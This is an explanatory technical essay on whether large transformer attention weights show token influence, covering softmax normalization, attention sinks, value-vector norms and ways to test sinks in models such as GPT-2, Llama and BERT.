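# Whether a large attention weight shows that a token influenced the output

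## What an attention weight is and what a row sum of one forces

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, computes for a pair of tokens. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks into which a model splits its text. When a transformer processes one token, it mixes in vectors computed from other tokens, and the attention weights set each vector's share of the mixture. An attention head does this mixing, and a model contains many heads. Researchers often print one head's weights as a grid, called an attention map, in which each row belongs to the token that receives the mixture and each column to a token that supplies part of it.

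The weights in each row of an attention map add up to exactly one, even when none of the tokens has information the head can use. A large weight, shown as a dark cell, can therefore mean that the head took information from one token and used it to influence another. It can also mean that the head found nothing useful and placed the weight there only because the row has to sum to one.

### How a head computes its output

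*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and tested it on translation. The base model ran eight attention heads in parallel in each layer. Its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers, so it produced 48 attention maps for each sentence.

For each token, the model keeps a running vector. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary item, and every head and layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

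A head computes three vectors from each token's residual stream, each by way of its own learned matrix: a query q, a key k and a value vector v. To produce its output for token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of every token j that i may look at. The result is the score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot product is high when the query and key point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. Vaswani and colleagues divided it by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors, because dot products tend to grow with d and they suspected that very large scores would stall training. In a language model that writes from left to right, token i can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

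The softmax function then turns the row of scores into a row of weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials in the row:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Every allowed token gets a positive weight. Each weight's denominator is the sum of all the numerators in its row, so the row adds up to one, which is called the row-sum constraint.

The weights now multiply the value vectors, and the sum is the head output:

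zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

One step remains. An output matrix W_O converts the head output to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result there. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, one can just as well project each value vector first and take the weighted sum afterwards:

zᵢ W_O = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ W_O)

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives a head's contribution in this one-line form, leaving aside normalization and the encoding of word order. In the original transformer paper, the last step instead lays the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately and adding the results, which justifies studying one head, and one token's term within it, in isolation.

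Queries and keys determine the attention weights, which set where the head takes information from. The value vectors and the output matrix determine what that information is. An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors or the output matrix.

Attention maps are easy to read as explanations because the weights are positive, they add up to 100 per cent, and each one belongs to a word the reader can see. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed maps from their own models. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020) lists interpretability among the usual arguments for the architecture, because one can look up the percentage to which a model "attended" to each input. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) calls the analysis of attention weights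 a standard approach that often implicitly treats a large weight as a sign of importance, though researchers have disputed that inference for years.

### What the row-sum constraint hides

Because each row sums to 1, a row with n allowed tokens has a largest weight of at least 1/n. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row has a single entry, in the top left corner of the map, and that entry is 1 whatever the text or the score.

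Adding the same constant to every score in a row also leaves the softmax weights unchanged. If every score drops by c, every exponential shrinks by the same factor exp(−c), which cancels between numerator and denominator. For example, the scores (4, 0, 0, 0) have exponentials 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, so the first token gets 54.6 / 57.6, or 0.948. Lowering all four scores by 5 gives (−1, −5, −5, −5). The exponentials are now 0.368 for the first token and 0.0067 for each of the others, but the first token still gets 0.948. Read naively, the first row contains one good match and the second contains four bad ones, of which the first is the least bad, yet both rows produce the same attention weights.

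Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* that lowering all the scores together therefore cannot reduce the total weight. Miller (2023), a programmer, gives an extreme case in an opinion post, *Attention Is Off By One*: if all k scores in a row fall towards minus infinity, each token still ends up with a weight of 1/k. This holds only if the scores fall in step. If one lags behind the rest, that token gets nearly all the weight, which is worse for anyone reading the attention map. Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which is equivalent to adding an option that has a fixed score of 0 and supplies nothing. With that change, the two example rows would no longer match, at 0.93 and 0.27.

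Printing the raw scores does not help much either. Adding a constant to every score in a row changes nothing the model computes afterwards, so accurate prediction during training does not depend on the scores' absolute values. A score of −1 or 4 therefore does not show by itself whether a token is a good or bad match. Only differences between scores matter, because the ratio of two weights in a row is the exponential of the difference between their scores. The weights rank the tokens against each other, and no row of weights can indicate that none of them match.

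A token's weight also depends on how many other tokens are in the row. A token whose score is 4 points higher than each of three others gets a weight of 0.948. If there are 999 others instead, the same 4-point lead gives it a weight of 0.052, even though its key and the query have not changed. Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that each weight is technically a function of every token in the row, because softmax normalizes over all of them.

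The constraint also limits the head's output. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, the output is a weighted average of the value vectors, and Richter and Wattenhofer point out that such an average always stays within the convex hull of those vectors. It can therefore be no longer than the longest value vector in the row. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (Liu, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight as a conserved quantity that a head can redistribute but never withhold. The paper also claims that no choice of scores can bring the output to zero unless the value vectors are zero. This is a little too strong, since two tokens with weights of 0.5 each and value vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) produce an output of exactly zero. A head can get close to zero by placing its weight on a token with a very short value vector or by balancing vectors that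 point in opposite directions, but not by giving out less weight in total.

### Two readings of a large weight

Suppose an attention map shows a weight of 0.948 on the first of four tokens. The head may have retrieved information from that token, meaning that the token's key matched the query and the head passes on content from its value vector. It is also possible that none of the four tokens held anything for this head to retrieve, but the weights still had to sum to one.

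The value vectors can make the difference very large. If the first token has a value vector of length 3 and the three others have value vectors of length 1 at most, the head output has a length of at least 2.8, and nearly all of it comes from the first token. If the first value vector is zero instead, and the weights and other value vectors stay the same, the head output has a length of at most 0.052, because the other three tokens have a weight of 0.017 each. Such an output is called a no-op because it barely changes the residual stream.

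Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, defines a task that requires both kinds of behaviour from one model. Each sequence opens with a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS) and contains one trigger token. The model must write the average of the tokens so far, excluding BOS, to the residual stream at the trigger, and the zero vector everywhere else. Ran-Milo adds that the analysis carries over almost unchanged to a task in which the model must extract one particular earlier token. A head that solved this second task could show a single dark cell in every row of its attention map. The cell would mark the retrieved token in the trigger's row and, in all other rows, the position that receives the weight while the head writes nothing.

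Researchers who describe the second reading mostly trace it to the normalization. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, explain that a query's weights must sum to one even when no key is relevant, and that the surplus tends to collect on particular tokens, known as attention sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls this surplus redundant attention weight and treats it as adding little to the output. The second reading doesn't establish that the surplus adds little, because it only explains why the weight is where it is. Whether the head output is also small depends on the value vector of the token that received the weight, which the attention map does not show.

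### Three meanings of "influence"

The word "influenced" can refer to at least three quantities, which can lead to different conclusions about whether the same token influenced anything.

The narrowest sense of influence is what the token adds to the head's output. This is one term of the sum, the attention weight times the projected value vector, aᵢⱼ (vⱼ W_O). Anyone with access to the model can compute it from one run on the text without changing anything. The length of this term alone can mislead, because terms from different tokens may reinforce or cancel each other.

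A different quantity is the change in the head's output when somebody alters the connection between the two tokens. The usual way is masking, which forbids token i to attend to token j. The row must still add up to one, so the remaining weights grow, each by the factor 1 / (1 − aᵢⱼ), and the head output becomes

(zᵢ − aᵢⱼ vⱼ) / (1 − aᵢⱼ)

With a weight of 0.948, that factor is about 19. The token whose value vector is zero adds nothing to the head output, but masking it makes the small contribution from the other three tokens 19 times as large, so a head whose output was close to zero now writes a vector of ordinary size. Conversely, if all four tokens have the same value vector, the first one supplies 95 per cent of the output, but masking it changes nothing because the other three then supply the same vector.

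The two quantities agree if one sets the value vector of token j to zero and leaves the weights unchanged, because the head output then loses exactly the term that the token had added. "Removing a token" can refer to either procedure, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which one each used.

The last meaning is the effect on the model's final prediction, which is what most people have in mind when they look at an attention map. Cunningham and Muça Cirone distinguish this effect from a token's share of the output. They compute the share first, then test it by setting the projected value vectors of selected tokens to zero in every layer and measuring how much worse the model predicts the text. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole heads. It defines a head's contribution as the average length of its output vectors, and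 its causal contribution as what changes when its output is replaced with zeros.

A large addition to a head's output may not affect the prediction, because another head may write the same information or later layers may not use it. Elhage and colleagues also report hints that some heads and other components erase what earlier layers wrote by reading it and adding its negative. A small addition may matter a good deal if a later layer responds strongly to its direction.

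An attention map labels each column with one token, but the value vector at that position can also carry information from other tokens. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes how the residual stream at each position takes in this information layer after layer. In the first layer, the value vector at the word "Paris" derives from the word itself. Twenty layers up, it derives from everything that the heads below have written at that position, which may include the subject of the sentence or a name from the previous paragraph. A head that attends to this position may be retrieving any of that information.

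## Why a head with nothing to retrieve still shows a large weight

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.95, and no projected value vector in the row has a norm (length) greater than 2. If that token's projected value vector has a norm of 2, the token adds a vector of norm 1.9 to the residual stream. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.05, so together they add a vector of norm at most 0.1. The output therefore has a norm of at least 1.8, and nearly all of it comes from the token with the large weight.

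If the same weight falls on a first token whose value vector has a norm of 0.02, that token adds only 0.019 to the output. The other tokens can together add at most 0.1, so the output has a norm of at most 0.119, less than a fifteenth of the norm of the retrieving head's output. In the resting head, the tokens with 5 per cent of the weight may together contribute five times as much as the token with 95 per cent, so a ranking by weight can put the main contributors at the bottom.

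In principle, a head could write almost nothing without giving any token a large weight. But Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model cannot do this for one kind of task.

### The trigger task and the proof

In the trigger task, a model must output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. The trigger can appear anywhere after BOS. Each token is a vector of at least five numbers. Three are flags that mark it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are its content, which Ran-Milo draws at random, except that BOS has zeros there. The loss is the largest error at any position of any possible sequence, so a model cannot get a low loss by being right most of the time.

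The theorem covers models with a single layer of softmax attention, however they were trained. As the loss approaches zero, the weight on BOS must approach 1 at every non-trigger position. More exactly, for any small ε and δ there is a loss η below which every such model gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at all those positions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sequences.

The proof is by contradiction. At position 1 the head can attend only to BOS, and the correct output there is zero, so the projected value vector of BOS can have a norm of at most η.

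Suppose that at some non-trigger position the head keeps a weight of 0.1 on an ordinary token, however small the loss becomes. The output there must still be close to zero, which might be possible if other tokens cancelled this token's term (its weight times its value vector). Ran-Milo rules that out by shortening the sequence to BOS and the ordinary token. BOS adds almost nothing, so the token's term must be tiny. Removing tokens from a softmax row can only raise the weights of those that remain, so the term was no larger in the long sequence. A similar argument with three tokens covers attention to an earlier ordinary token and limits the term's norm to 4η. With a weight of 0.1, the token's value vector then has a norm of at most 40η, which goes to zero with the loss.

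At the trigger, however, the head needs that value vector. Suppose the sequence is BOS, z, t, where z is one of these ordinary tokens and t is the trigger. The correct output at t is (z + t)/2. Since BOS and z supply almost nothing, the head can write only a multiple of the trigger's own value vector. If z is replaced with another ordinary token whose value vector is just as small but whose content differs by a fixed amount, the correct output changes. Because each token has at least two content numbers, Ran-Milo can choose the replacement so that this change doesn't lie along the trigger's value vector. The head's output then can't change to match, so the loss stays above some fixed amount, which contradicts the assumption that it shrinks.

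A head that must write zero at positions after the trigger has to give the trigger almost no weight there, because the trigger's value vector has a norm of nearly 1 or more. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence then reduces this case to the one already solved.

A token has only one value vector, which the head uses at every position that attends to it. If the token's content is used at the trigger, its value vector must be of ordinary size, so putting weight on it at other positions would add unwanted content to the output. BOS contributes nothing to the average, so its value vector can be close to zero without harming the result.

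The proof also works when the weights in a row don't add up to exactly one, as long as their sum never falls below some fixed positive amount and no weight grows when another token joins the row. The theorem doesn't cover Miller's softmax, because the extra 1 in its denominator lets the sum get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Several layers, and attention without a row sum

Ran-Milo proves a much weaker result for models with several layers. If the trigger is at position 3 or later, with high probability at least one layer puts nearly all its weight on BOS for at least one non-trigger position. The theorem does not identify the layer. It also applies only to a stack of attention layers, without a real transformer's residual connections or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the small networks that process each token separately after each attention step.

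To separate the effect of the task from that of the softmax, Ran-Milo replaces the softmax with ReLU attention. This rule sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens after BOS so far, so the weights in a row don't have to sum to 1 and can all be zero. A simple choice of matrices then solves the task perfectly. The score is 1 from the trigger to any token except BOS, and 0 for every other pair. With the trigger at position j, each of the j − 1 tokens after BOS gets a weight of 1/(j − 1) and BOS gets none, which produces the exact average. At all other positions, every weight is zero, and so is the output.

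Ran-Milo trained models on sequences of 16 tokens, and their attention weights on 1,000 test sequences matched the theory. The one-layer softmax model put a weight close to 1 on BOS at every non-trigger position, with hardly any variation between sequences. The ReLU model reached similar accuracy with a weight near 0 on BOS.

Ran-Milo also trained deeper models, this time with residual connections. In a two-layer softmax model with two heads per layer, all four heads formed sinks. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, each layer had at least one sink head, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no weight. None of the ReLU models formed a sink.

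### How far the result carries over to language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to write exact zeros, so a head can write a small useless vector as long as later layers ignore it or another head cancels it. The theorem therefore applies only to heads whose function resembles the trigger task, and the number of such heads in a trained model cannot be derived mathematically. As evidence that some exist, Ran-Milo cites heads in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B that other researchers observed switching between active and inactive states.

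Ran-Milo shows that a head that must sometimes write nothing needs a sink. The theorem starts from a model whose output is already known to be close to zero, so seeing a sink in an attention map isn't enough to conclude that the head is writing nothing.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that the row-sum constraint plays a part in language models too. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, they trained models with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight from its own score alone and doesn't normalize the row. Sinks did not emerge in these models at sizes up to 1 billion parameters, and they conclude that sinks come at least partly from the softmax normalization. The models were small by present standards, but the result comes from ordinary text and agrees with the ReLU control.

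### How short a sink's value vector must be

The trigger theorem concerns the limit in which the error vanishes. For a head that writes a little, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound that works with finite numbers. Suppose the sink receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head output has a norm of at most δ, and no value vector in the row has a norm above V. Then the norm of the sink's value vector satisfies

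‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The sink's term equals the head output minus the other tokens' terms. The output has a norm of at most δ and the other tokens add at most εV, so the sink's term has a norm of at most δ + εV. That term is also the sink's value vector times a weight of at least 1 − ε, so the value vector has a norm of at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). This requires measuring the value vectors and the output in the same space, either both before the output matrix or both after it.

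If the sink weight is 0.95, the head's output norm is at most 0.1 and the largest value norm in the row is 2, then the sink's value vector has a norm of at most (0.1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95, or about 0.21. That is about a tenth of the largest norm. If the sink's norm is 1 instead, the output norm must be at least 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the head is active. When many tokens attend to such a sink, the head adds nearly the same vector to all of them, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. They tested both cases on vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, but the bound follows from algebra and holds for any softmax head.

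The bound also holds when a head's output is close to zero because the terms of several tokens cancel. With the same limits on the output and the value norms, the bound rises from 0.21 at a sink weight of 0.95 to 0.63 at 0.8. Below a sink weight of about 0.53, it exceeds 2, the largest norm in the row, and so rules out no value norm in that row.

Many studies use a much lower threshold for a sink. Gu and colleagues count a head as having one if the first token's average weight exceeds 0.3. At that weight, a head's output may be small either because the first token's value vector is short or because the other tokens' contributions cancel a long one.

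When one token has a very large weight, the other tokens can cancel its contribution only if its value vector is short. At a weight of 0.95, they can bring the output to exactly zero only if the sink's value norm is at most about 0.105. They would also have to produce the same opposing vector in every row that uses the sink, even though the tokens and their weights change from row to row. A short value vector works in all those rows without this cancellation. When Fesser and colleagues trained a small head to write nothing for some tokens, it learned a sink with a value norm near zero in every run.

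### How the first token gets its high score

Surplus weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the output, but the head also has to give that token a high score. In a left-to-right model, the first token has two advantages. Every later token can attend to it, and it can attend only to itself, so its vector in each layer depends only on its own embedding and position. If the first token is always BOS, that vector is the same in every text.

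Gu and colleagues examined the first token in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. From an early layer onwards, its residual stream has a far larger norm than those of other tokens. Its key and value vectors are nevertheless much shorter than average, because the model normalizes the residual stream before each head uses it. The first token still gets a high score because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of most other tokens. Gu and colleagues compare the first token to a key bias, which receives extra attention without adding much to the output.

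If the first token's score is high and hardly depends on the attending token, the first token gets most of the weight by default. For example, the scores (4, 0, 0, 0) give it a weight of 0.948. If one of the other tokens then matches the query with a score of 8, that token's weight rises to 0.981 and the first token's falls to 0.018. The head doesn't need a separate mechanism for detecting a match, because a matching token has to score higher than the first token to take most of the weight.

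Repeated text shows what makes the first token stand out. Gu and colleagues found a first-token sink in 99 per cent of Llama 3 8B's heads on natural text, but in none when the input was a single repeated token. Llama uses position only when it compares queries and keys, so identical tokens at the start of a text have identical residual streams. Each of them then looks like a first token, and the weight spreads over all of them. GPT-2 XL still had sinks in 62 per cent of its heads on repeated text, against 77 per cent on natural text. It adds a separate learned vector to the embedding at each position, which keeps the first token distinct even when all the tokens are the same.

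*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces that position vector through the smallest GPT-2 model. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with extremely large values at three of its 768 coordinates. In later layers, the key matrices turn those coordinates into a key that points in much the same direction as the query bias, a constant vector that a head adds to all its queries. The dot product of this key and the bias is therefore large, and because every query includes the bias, it adds the same large amount to every token's attention score for the first position.

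To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered parts of the model while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each. Unaltered, the model gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 in the middle and later layers. Setting the query bias to zero reduced this to 0.251. Replacing the position vector at the first position with the one for position 2 reduced it to 0.017. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left it at 0.561, so the sink in GPT-2 depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there.

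None of these parts is essential to sinks in general. Many newer models form sinks without a query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without position encodings. Damaging any one part of GPT-2's mechanism weakens its sink, but a model that never had that part learns to produce a sink another way. Ran-Milo and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks meet some need of the computation, but they don't identify that need.

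### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks protect a deep model from mixing its tokens' vectors too much. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens, and many rounds of averaging make the vectors more alike. In the extreme case, they all end up close to their common mean, and the model can no longer tell the tokens apart.

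They measure how far a small change to one token alters the final vector of another. They derive an upper limit by adding up the contributions of all the routes the change can take through the layers. Each contribution is a product of attention weights, with an extra term for steps where the change stays at the same token. If a head gives BOS a weight of 0.95, a step between two other tokens has a weight of at most 0.05 in that head, and two such steps multiply to at most 0.0025. A change to a later token cannot travel through BOS, because BOS cannot attend to anything after it.

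Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. They changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' vectors moved. Without BOS, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. This fits the argument, but deleting BOS also gives Gemma an unusual input, which may account for part of the difference. The upper limit is also incomplete because it treats the attention weights as fixed when the word changes.

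On the mixing account, weight on BOS slows mixing whether or not BOS has a short value vector. A long value vector would add the same vector to every token, but it would carry no information from one token to another. Protection against mixing can therefore explain a dark column in an attention map without implying that the head writes nothing. Barbero and colleagues do find a very short BOS value vector in one head of Gemma 7B, and they regard a near-zero output as one of the things that sinks make possible.

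### Training conditions, and where the accounts conflict

Sinks are absent at the start of training. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps and saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000. With a lower learning rate, sinks appeared later and were weaker. With too little training data, the models overfitted and formed no sinks. When models were trained so that the opening tokens of a text could all attend to one another, sinks formed among those tokens and not only at the first. This is consistent with the first token becoming a sink because of the left-to-right rule.

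These findings are mostly compatible because they concern different questions. The GPT-2 circuit shows how a position gets a high score from every token, and the key bias in Llama has the same effect without GPT-2's query bias. The training experiments show when such a mechanism develops. The trigger task and the mixing account each give a reason for having one, and both reasons can hold, since a head that attends mostly to BOS also mixes less information between tokens.

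The two reasons lead to different expectations. Ran-Milo's one-layer model needs a sink although it has no repeated averaging to guard against, so over-mixing cannot be the only cause. But the trigger task gives no reason for sinks to become stronger in larger models or in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues predict both effects and report support from the Llama 3.1 family, where about 80 per cent of the heads in the 405-billion-parameter model form strong sinks. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found clearer sinks in larger models only in Pythia, where even the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had sinks. Sinks may therefore become stronger with model size in some families but not in general.

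Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are necessary or a by-product of training. Gu and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Without it, 15 per cent of heads had a first-token sink. At a setting of 0.5 the share rose to 41 per cent, yet the model predicted slightly worse, with a validation loss of 3.80 instead of 3.72. At 5.0 the sinks disappeared, but the loss rose to 5.24. The task's need for some inactive heads cannot explain why a slightly worse model has almost three times as many sinks. The most likely explanation is that some heads need a sink for the work they do, and that training settings strongly affect how many others form one.

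## First check: whether the weight follows the content

A reader who has only attention maps can still test whether a large weight depends on the text. If a head is retrieving something, the weight should move when that thing moves or disappears. A weight that the head places by default should stay where it is, whatever the other words are.

The first check is to look at the whole column under the token rather than a single dark cell. A large weight in one row, or in a few rows that have something in common, is consistent with retrieval. If the weight is large for nearly every later token, the position is probably a sink, because verbs, commas and names are unlikely to all require information from the same token.

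The next step is to replace the words, keeping the first token and the length the same, and run the model again. If the same position still gets a large weight, the original words did not cause it.

The last step is to add a pattern the head might respond to, such as a repeated phrase, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. A resting head should then shift most of its weight to the match in the rows concerned, and only in those rows. This step is the most informative because its prediction can fail, but it requires a guess about what the head does. Without a guess, one can only try many kinds of text and look for rows where the dark column breaks off. Even if it never does, the head may still respond to a pattern that was not tested.

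### Changes that remove the sink itself

Some changes to a text remove the sink, which can make the weight appear to follow the content. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with BOS always in first place. With BOS present, 91 per cent of the heads had a first-token sink. Without it, almost none did, and the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In similar models trained without a fixed BOS, 65 per cent of the heads used whatever token came first as the sink. Replacing a text and omitting the BOS may therefore scatter the weight for reasons unrelated to the words. Repeating a single token is also a bad test, because it removes the sink in Llama models.

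Random tokens make a better test. Gu and colleagues drew tokens at random from each model's vocabulary and measured the share of heads with a first-token sink. It fell from 99 to 91 per cent in Llama 3 8B, from 92 to 90 in Llama 2 7B, from 77 to 70 in GPT-2 XL and from 97 to 75 in Mistral 7B. Most of these sinks clearly don't depend on meaningful text. But the share fell in all four models, even though random text gives heads less to retrieve and so should produce more sinks. Something other than a lack of useful tokens must also affect the weight.

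### The usual sink measure

Gu and colleagues turned the look down the column into a number. For the token at position k in a text of T tokens, they average the weights it receives from every row that can attend to it:

αₖ = (aₖₖ + … + a_Tₖ) / (T − k + 1)

A head counts as having a first-token sink if its α₁ exceeds 0.3. A model's score is the share of its heads that exceed this threshold.

Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and makes the score depend less on text length than higher thresholds do. The score still tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

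The reported share of heads with sinks depends heavily on the threshold. Barbero and colleagues used 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family and found sinks in 46 per cent of the heads of the 8-billion-parameter model, far below the 99 per cent that Gu and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B at 0.3. The models and texts also differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Comparisons between conditions depend less on the threshold. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeated its main comparisons at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and found the same trends. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the 0.3 threshold to Mamba, which has no softmax attention but yields a matrix resembling an attention map. The rows of that matrix need not add up to one, so 0.3 no longer represents a share of the row's total.

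α₁ is an average over rows, so it gives little information about any one row. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.95 in 60 rows of a 64-token text and 0.02 in the four rows where it finds a match. The average is 0.89, well above either threshold, even though the head retrieves something in four rows. Another head might give the first token 0.4 in every row and spread the rest over useful words, and it would also count as a sink head at the 0.3 threshold. The measure can identify a suspicious column, but the reader still has to look at the row in question.

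A measure that covers only the first token can also miss sinks elsewhere. In the image generator SD3, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1 per cent of the time. In language models, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token always must, and position 16 then became a sink in more heads. The same intervention worked at positions 8 and 32. Computing αₖ for every column is therefore safer.

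Su and colleagues describe an alternative that does this. It adds up the weight each token receives and checks whether the total exceeds a large multiple of the average total, such as 1,000 times. Each row's weights sum to one, so the average total is exactly one, and a token needs a total above 1,000 to qualify. No token can exceed 1,000 in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, so short texts need a much smaller multiple.

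### Heads that switch between resting and retrieving

Researchers noticed that some heads put their weight on a default token years before they called such a token a sink. BERT, an early transformer from Google, reads a text in both directions and adds two markers, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through BERT's 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the weight went to the two [SEP] tokens, which would have received about 1/64 in total if the weight had been spread evenly over 128 tokens.

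One head in layer 8 specializes in direct objects. The object of a verb puts its largest weight on another word on the correct verb 86.8 per cent of the time. A rule that always picks the word two places to the left is right 40 per cent of the time. Words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head, so a single attention map can show the head picking out verbs in some rows and apparently inactive in others.

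Clark and colleagues also found evidence against another explanation, that the model stores a summary of the passage at [SEP] for other heads to read. They reasoned that [SEP] would then have to attend widely to the passage, but it gave more than 90 per cent of its weight to itself and the other [SEP]. They also computed gradients, which measure how fast BERT's prediction error changes when one attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for weights on [SEP] were very small, so attending slightly more or less to it made little difference to the output. They took this as support for the idea that [SEP] is a no-op. The gradient test requires access to the model and covers only tiny changes. Why gradients vanish at a resting position is a question for the third check.

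BERT also has heads that fit neither pattern. Four of them give more than half their weight, on average, to the previous token, and five do the same with the next one. Changing the words leaves the same diagonal stripe on the attention map, but the head now attends to different words and may well pass on information from them. A weight that doesn't change with the content is therefore a sign that the head is inactive only if the weight also stays at one position.

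Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that seems to respond to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to BOS. They compare this to an if-else statement. Anyone with the model can test this description by changing "it's" to "it is", which should send the weight back to BOS in the row after the apostrophe, provided that the model treats the apostrophe as a separate token. They also caution that in a long enough text, even a sharp weight will spread out because more tokens compete for it.

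The Gemma head switches from one token to the next. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found one in Llama 2 7B that switches with the kind of text. Head 25 in layer 16, counting from zero, is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. In the attention maps reprinted by Ran-Milo, the weights form varied patterns on code but concentrate on the first position on Wikipedia text.

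The check can mislead if the new text is too similar to the old one. Someone who tried this head on ten Wikipedia articles would find the same dark column every time and might conclude that the head does nothing. Comparing the articles with code corrects that mistake, but code is a kind of text, so the comparison doesn't show which tokens the head responds to or what it does with them.

Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model on artificial text so that they would know what triggered the head they were studying. After most characters in this text, the next one follows probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the text repeats the character just before the trigger. The trained head attended to that earlier character in the trigger rows and to BOS in the others. When Guo and colleagues set the attention layer's output to zero, predictions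 after triggers became worse than random guesses, but predictions after other characters did not get worse. In this small model, large weights on BOS did mark the rows in which the head had nothing to contribute.

Induction heads are the clearest example in real language models. When a token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time, which helps the model continue a repeated passage. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, observed such heads in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama 3 8B. On ordinary text, where most passages do not repeat, these heads attend mainly to BOS. Three of the GPT-2 heads placed between 0.79 and 0.97 of their weight on it.

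Li then gave the models BOS followed by a string of random tokens and an exact copy of the string. In the first copy, the induction heads kept their weight on BOS. In the second, they put between 0.84 and 0.93 of it on the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. Both copies contain the same meaningless sequence of tokens, so neither the tokens nor their meaning can explain the difference. The second copy comes later in the text, but a preference for late positions would not put the weight on the corresponding token each time.

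The effect is clearer in some models than in others. Li summarizes each head's map with one number that describes how much differences between tokens can grow when one applies the map repeatedly. The more a head behaved like an induction head, the more this number tended to rise on repeated text. The correlation was 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia, but only 0.18 in Llama. Heads that attend to the previous token whether or not the text repeats showed no such rise.

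### Deleting the sink and rescaling the rest

Deleting a sink's column because it takes up so much of the map, then rescaling the other weights to add up to one, can make a small weight look large. Suppose the sink holds 0.95, one word holds 0.03 and all other tokens share 0.02. After rescaling, the word has 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.60. The head now appears to attend strongly to that word, although it put almost no weight on any word before the deletion.

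In another row, the sink may hold only 0.05 and the same word 0.57. After rescaling, the word again has 0.60. The word's original weights differ by a factor of 19, and so do its contributions to the head's output if its value vector is the same, but the two rescaled rows are identical. Plotting software can cause the same problem without changing the weights. If it drops the first column and fits the colour scale to the largest remaining value, a weight of 0.03 may be the darkest cell in the plot.

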